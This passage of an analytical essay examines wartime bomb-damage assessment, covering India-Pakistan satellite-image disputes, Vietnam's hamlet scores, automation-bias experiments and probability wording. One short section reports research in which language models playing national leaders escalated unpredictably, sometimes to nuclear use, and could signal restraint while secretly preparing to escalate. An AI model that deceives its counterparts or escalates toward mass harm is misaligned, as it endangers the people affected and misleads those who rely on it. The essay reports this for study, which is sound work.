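Indian officials replied that the bombs were designed to pierce a roof and explode inside, leaving only small holes, and that the air force had radar images showing hits. Overhead images do miss damage beneath an intact roof, as the Haitian earthquake showed. But this explanation does not account for the craters outside. The Australian analysts noticed that these lay at similar distances from the nearest buildings, which suggests that the bombs were accurate but had the wrong coordinates. India did not release its radar images,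 and Pakistan kept journalists out of the school for six weeks, which was enough time to repair a roof. A miss remains the better explanation, although the outside evidence does not entirely exclude a hit.

The images came too late to affect the most dangerous decisions. Pakistan retaliated on 27 February, dropping bombs near Indian military positions and shooting down an Indian fighter. The next day it announced that it would free the captured pilot. The first independent analyses appeared only around then. Pakistan's army did not need them because it could inspect the site itself.

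The governments' public disagreement may even have helped both sides stop. India's leaders could tell voters that they had punished the militants, and Pakistan's could say that India had missed and that a limited response was enough. Pakistan said it had deliberately aimed its response at open ground. If clear images had shown hundreds of dead on the first morning, Pakistan's government would have faced pressure to hit back harder. India's government might have felt obliged to try again before an election weeks away if Indian voters had concluded from the images that the bombs missed.

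This is consistent with Fearon, whose argument concerns what leaders privately believe. Leaders also need a way to justify stopping in public, and an unresolved claim can provide one. But the evidence that this happened in 2019 is circumstantial. Foreign diplomats were also pressing India and Pakistan to stop, and the pilot's release gave both governments an obvious opportunity to do so.

### May 2025

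The next clash was larger. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir on 7 May 2025. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets that night, and later raised the number to six. Three days of drone and missile attacks followed. On 10 May India hit Pakistani air bases, Pakistan fired at Indian ones, and the two governments agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

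*The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* published their main analyses of the satellite images four days later. The *Post* found damage at six or more Pakistani airfields, including hangars and runways. The *Times* also found clear damage at Pakistani bases, but much less than India had claimed. It found little visible sign of the damage Pakistan claimed to have done in India. Pakistan had said, for example, that it destroyed an S-400 air-defence system at Adampur. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited the base on 13 May and spoke in front of an S-400 launcher. His appearance there was good evidence that at least one launcher was intact, but a full system has several launchers and radars.

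These analyses came after the ceasefire, so they can't have caused it. Commercial images of some sites that India hit on 7 May circulated during the fighting and largely confirmed India's claim to have hit them. The fighting still widened, but this is weak evidence that published images have no calming effect, since both armies had better information about their own bases than any newspaper did.

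The images were also least useful for checking the most politically important claim, that Pakistan had shot down Indian jets. The evidence was wreckage scattered across Indian territory, and India said nothing definite until 31 May, when its top general acknowledged losing aircraft but denied that the number was six. In August India's air force chief said that India had shot down five Pakistani fighters and a larger aircraft, which Pakistan denied. As in 2019, both governments kept claiming successes that satellite images could neither confirm nor refute.

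This probably made it easier for both to stop in the short run, but it poses a danger in the next crisis. If Indian leaders believe their air force would win 70% of the time and Pakistani leaders put India's chance at 40%, the 30-point gap exceeds the combined fighting costs of 20 in the earlier example, and the two will find it hard to settle. Published images could narrow that gap if leaders accepted them, but neither government withdrew its main claims. Overall, the images appear to have corrected the public record but done little to restrain or provoke either government.

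The public record does not show machine learning behind the official claims in either clash. The outside analysts mostly compared images by eye.

### What armed forces have automated

Most documented military uses of machine learning come before a strike. The Pentagon's Project Maven trains models on drone video and other images to detect people, vehicles and other objects, and combines many data streams on one screen. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed during a 2019 raid in Syria. A commander ordered an attack, which killed two farm workers and maimed a third, according to the survivor. Maven was detecting a target, so the case is not evidence of how well a model could judge the damage afterwards. A fuller account, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), reports that the number of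 US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms assisted is still classified.

Israel's war in Gaza suggests that automating target selection can lead an army to check the results of its strikes less often. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that the army often saved time by skipping the usual check of whom it had killed in strikes on low-ranking suspects. The army denied using a system that identifies militants, and said that analysts examine each target. If the officers were right, software could now suggest targets faster than people could assess the strikes.

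There are fewer public examples of automation after a strike. In 1967, Orr and Spohn proposed a statistical model for judging bomb damage from indirect evidence. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit helped create the xBD image collection and ran the xView2 competition, but the resulting models are best known for their use in wildfires and earthquakes. The US military has supported automatic damage mapping, but these examples do not show that commanders rely on it when they order a second strike.

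Ukraine has organised the reporting of strikes more openly. Drone units upload video of their hits, and staff check the footage before awarding points that the units can spend on equipment. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. The system is digital, but according to public descriptions, people make the final decision. Units also have a reason to report damaged targets as destroyed, so a model trained on their reports could overestimate destruction if nobody checked it.

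A model could plausibly speed up the first phase of assessment, since a collapsed hangar is visible from above. It would help much less with Fordow's centrifuges or a missile behind a blocked tunnel, because the images don't show their condition. Speed also increases the number of mistakes if the error rates stay the same. At the rates in the launcher example, an air force that attacks 1,000 targets will list 90 surviving targets as destroyed.

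To measure those rates, an armed force has to compare its model's damage assessments with what inspectors find on the ground, as the US Air Force tried to do for its pilots' claims in Kosovo. No armed force appears to have published such a test of an automated system in wartime. Without one, a commander can't tell whether the chance that a target reported as destroyed actually survived is one in eight or closer to one in two.

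## Vietnam's computerised scores and later experiments: trust in machine-made numbers

Commanders have to decide how far to trust a number even when they don't know its error rate. US officials faced this problem in South Vietnam, where the war had no front line whose movement would show who was winning. In January 1967 the US mission there began grading the security of more than 12,000 hamlets under the Hamlet Evaluation System.

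Each month, the American officer advising each district graded every hamlet in it on 18 indicators, from A (best) to E. Nine indicators covered security, such as guerrilla activity nearby, and nine covered political and economic development, such as schooling. Staff at province level reviewed the grades, and a computer in Saigon compiled them. A hamlet's overall grade was the average of its indicators, and officials counted everyone in an A, B or C hamlet as "relatively secure". A hamlet graded D on every security indicator and B on every development indicator would average C, so its residents would count as relatively secure.

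The totals were only as good as the advisers' judgements. Pool, Fowler and colleagues tested those judgements for the US Army in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968). From August 1967 the researchers visited 40 district teams and compared the advisers' ratings with those of residents, hamlet chiefs and outside analysts. They found the ratings reasonably reliable for security trends but less clearly so for development, and saw no sign that advisers were inflating them. They judged the system sound for districts and the whole country, but found some indicators questionable for individual hamlets.

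Reliability here means that different observers agreed. Pool and colleagues could not test validity, which is agreement with the truth, because nobody had an independent measure of who controlled a hamlet. An adviser and an analyst who relied on the same district chief could agree and both be wrong. Advisers also changed the most ratings at the beginning and in the middle of their tours, so some of the recorded gains and setbacks were probably changes in the advisers' opinions.

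Later researchers could test the scores' validity only indirectly. In 2009 the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher found that violence in the hamlet records broadly fitted their theory about where armed groups kill civilians. This is some evidence that the scores measured control, but advisers may have lowered a hamlet's grade because of the killings.

In late 1967, before such tests had been done, officials publicly cited a figure of about 67% of the population living in relatively secure places as evidence of progress. The figure fell to about 60% after communist forces attacked cities and towns across the country in the Tet Offensive at the end of January 1968. By 1970 the official figure was 93%, but it covered only the rural population and the military had changed the scoring method, so it is not directly comparable with the 67% from 1967.

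### A rounded score and a choice of targets

The revised system asked 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, and a computer combined the answers by Bayes' rule. In an example with invented figures, the computer starts with even odds that a hamlet is insecure. The adviser reports that local officials sleep elsewhere, which is true of 60% of insecure hamlets and 20% of secure ones, so the odds of insecurity become 3 to 1. The adviser adds that guerrillas collect taxes there, which is true of 40% of insecure hamlets and 10% of secure ones. This multiplies the odds by four, to 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. But if the officials sleep elsewhere because of the tax collectors, the calculation counts much of the same evidence twice, and 92% is too high.

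The computer calculated a score for each hamlet from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), then rounded it to a whole number. According to Dell and Querubin's *Nation building through foreign intervention*, it could not store or print the unrounded scores, so Air Force planners choosing which hamlets to bomb never saw them. A hamlet scoring 1.49 appeared as a 1 and a hamlet scoring 1.51 as a 2, although the difference meant almost nothing. Hamlets whose scores had only just been rounded down were substantially more likely to be bombed than those whose scores had only just been rounded up.

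Hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold had been alike before the bombing, so comparing them afterwards shows the bombing's effects. Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. A bombed hamlet could therefore get a lower score the next time and become more likely to be targeted again.

The planners were relying on scores for single hamlets, although Pool and colleagues had found some of the earlier ratings questionable for that use. They may have trusted the scores because a computer had produced them, or they may have had doubts but no better information about thousands of places they could not visit. Officials who cited the national totals had political reasons to do so, however the totals were made. Experiments can separate trust in computers from these other reasons, because researchers can present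 the same advice as coming from a person or a machine.

### Identifying aircraft with a computer's advice

Psychologists distinguish automation bias, accepting a machine's output without checking it properly, from algorithm aversion, rejecting output that should be trusted. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail.

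In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers most often for the human when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate of switching by only about 1.7 percentage points.

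Experience with AI had a larger effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% for those with some background, and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. The fall at the top is the least certain part because few participants scored that high, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

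Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. Participants had good reason to take advice, since in the practice rounds they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages are shares of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8% for cadets and 18% for the public,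 after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably far too high. It evidently includes rounds in which participants kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with, because the number of rounds analysed matches all the easier rounds with AI advice. Only about half the advice was correct, so if these were all real rejections, participants would have refused correct advice about 90% of the time.

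The cadets' training may explain why they were harder to mislead, but the comparison can't prove it. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools had become much more common, and more of them were studying science or engineering. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Both experiments differed from a real crisis, since nobody's life depended on the answers. Each participant worked alone for a few minutes to recognise an aircraft, whereas a damage assessor may have hours, several sources and a superior who hopes for a particular result. The experiments also did not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not alert them to it, as when an analyst never looks at a ruined house because the model did not flag it.

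Real accidents show that people can trust machines too much or too little when the stakes are high. In 2003 errors in the Patriot air-defence system's automatic identification contributed to two attacks on friendly aircraft that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an organisational habit of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from the ship's computer system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes Army and Navy air defence among its case studies and recommends changes to training, design and procedures, because warning individual operators is not enough.

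### Probabilities in words and in numbers

Many intelligence analysts avoid numerical probabilities because they fear that a figure such as 65% might make a guess look scientific. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* on 407 national security officials, mostly military officers, and about 3,000 members of the public. In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed action, such as a hostage rescue, and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others read that the chance was 65%.

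Numbers made people more cautious. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Support for action also fell among the public. In the other group of officials, who read three different scenarios, the overall fall in support for action was too small to distinguish from chance.

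Participants who saw numbers may have been reacting to a riskier mission than those who saw words. The survey translated "unlikely", the chance that the rescue would harm civilians, as 35%, but earlier research that Friedman and colleagues cite found that people usually take the word to mean about 16%. The survey translated "likely" and "very likely" as 65% and 80%, although people usually read them as 69% and 85%. The chance of finding the hostages and bringing them out alive was 52% (0.65 × 0.80) with the survey's numbers and 59% with the usual readings. The result still counts against the fear that numbers push officials into action, but it is weaker evidence that numbers make them think more carefully.

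In the second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An estimate of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so the score heavily penalises confident mistakes.

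Officials who answered in numbers scored 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Assigning other reasonable numerical meanings to the phrases shrinks the gap to 6–8%. Among participants with better than average accuracy, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Answering in numbers therefore seems to increase overconfidence mostly among people who are already poor at the task.

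Officials are overconfident with words too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports over 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only about 57% of the time, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. An official who always says 90% for statements that are true 57% of the time gets an average Brier score of 0.35, and would improve it to 0.25 by saying 57%.

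Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274. This was a useful gain for so little effort, but the result was still worse than the 0.250 participants would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Most questions concerned facts that participants had to judge quickly from memory, so the study measures their first instincts. Several analysts normally review a damage assessment before it reaches a commander, and nobody knows how much of the overconfidence remains after their review.

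### War games played by language models

Researchers have also begun to put AI models in the officials' place. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons, and their choices followed no predictable pattern. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports 21 nuclear crisis games between three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. It could signal restraint while preparing to escalate.

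These games measure what models choose in an invented crisis. They are weak evidence of how a government would act, since a model has no voters, allies or soldiers to lose, and newer models may choose differently. They also provide little evidence about damage estimates, because the researchers compared models and scenarios, not different reports of the same damage.

A test of that question would give every player the same crisis and change only the report. One group would read that a strike had destroyed 70 of 100 launchers, another that it had destroyed between 55 and 85, and a third that software had produced the figure of 70. Comparing how often each group struck again would show the effect of giving a range or of attributing the figure to software. Researchers could run the same test on officers, whose answers would be more relevant than a model's.

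### Presenting an uncertain number

In 2020 van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments in which members of the public read statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Adding a numerical range lowered trust in the figure only slightly, while a verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. The evidence comes from peacetime, but it suggests that an agency would probably lose little credibility by publishing a range for the number of damaged buildings.

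Ranges would also have helped with Vietnam's rounded scores. A planner who saw "1.2 to 1.8" instead of "2" would have known that the hamlet might be a 1 or a 2. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested the effect of such rounding on 888,328 political forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). Grouping numerical forecasts into the broad categories that intelligence agencies use for verbal ones consistently made them less accurate. Analysts can keep the detail in their estimates and still tell readers how uncertain those estimates are.

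Error rates help only if readers can apply them to the case at hand. In 1998 Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to work out the chance that a patient with a positive test was ill. They got 10% of the answers right when the information came as percentages, and 46% when it came as counts of patients. Analysts could similarly write in a damage report that, of 72 launchers reported destroyed, about nine can probably still fire. A commander needs that number to decide on a second strike and can't get it from a recall of 90%.

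However, a misleading accuracy claim could do real harm. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good judgement, which it usually would be in real life, but in the experiment the "well tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. Trained users may therefore be the most affected by a loosely worded figure, such as the 92.5% in the abstract of the Gaza radar study.

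A second estimate is most useful when the person making it has not seen the first. In the aircraft experiments, everyone had to answer before receiving advice, and wrong advice still persuaded some of them. People who see the machine's answer first might follow it more often, though these experiments did not test that. Earlier studies that Friedman reviews found that group discussion sometimes reduces individual errors and sometimes makes them worse, so it is not a dependable substitute for an independent estimate.

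Two assessors may also disagree because they were asked opposite questions. Friedman gave some officials a statement, such as that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and gave others the reverse. The two average probabilities should have added up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%, because people lean towards whatever statement they are asked about. An assessor asked whether a bunker was destroyed may therefore give a higher probability of destruction than one asked whether it survived.

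There is less experimental evidence that recording which parts of an estimate came from a model corrects people's trust in it. Cadets switched at nearly the same rate whether the survey called the adviser an AI or a human, so a label alone may change little. The record is mainly useful later, when someone finds a fault. A reader can subtract UNOSAT's "possibly damaged" buildings from its totals for Gaza because UNOSAT reports them separately. In 1968, Pool and colleagues similarly proposed that advisers put an asterisk beside any rating they had changed because they saw a hamlet differently, so that analysts would not mistake it for a change in the hamlet itself.

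Rough outside estimates are useful because a national government will usually make its own claims about damage, and nobody can test them without an outside estimate. Even the low-confidence first report on Iran's nuclear sites gave the public a reason to doubt the official account, and the rough radar counts for Gaza showed the scale of the destruction early in the war. Some critics would rather have no number than a bad one, which is the right choice for a single house if the method can't judge single houses.

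Even the hamlet scores gave officials a figure to revise, which a general claim that the war was going well would not have done. Officials had used the scores to advertise progress, but because advisers reported every month by fixed rules, the same system recorded the setback after the Tet Offensive.
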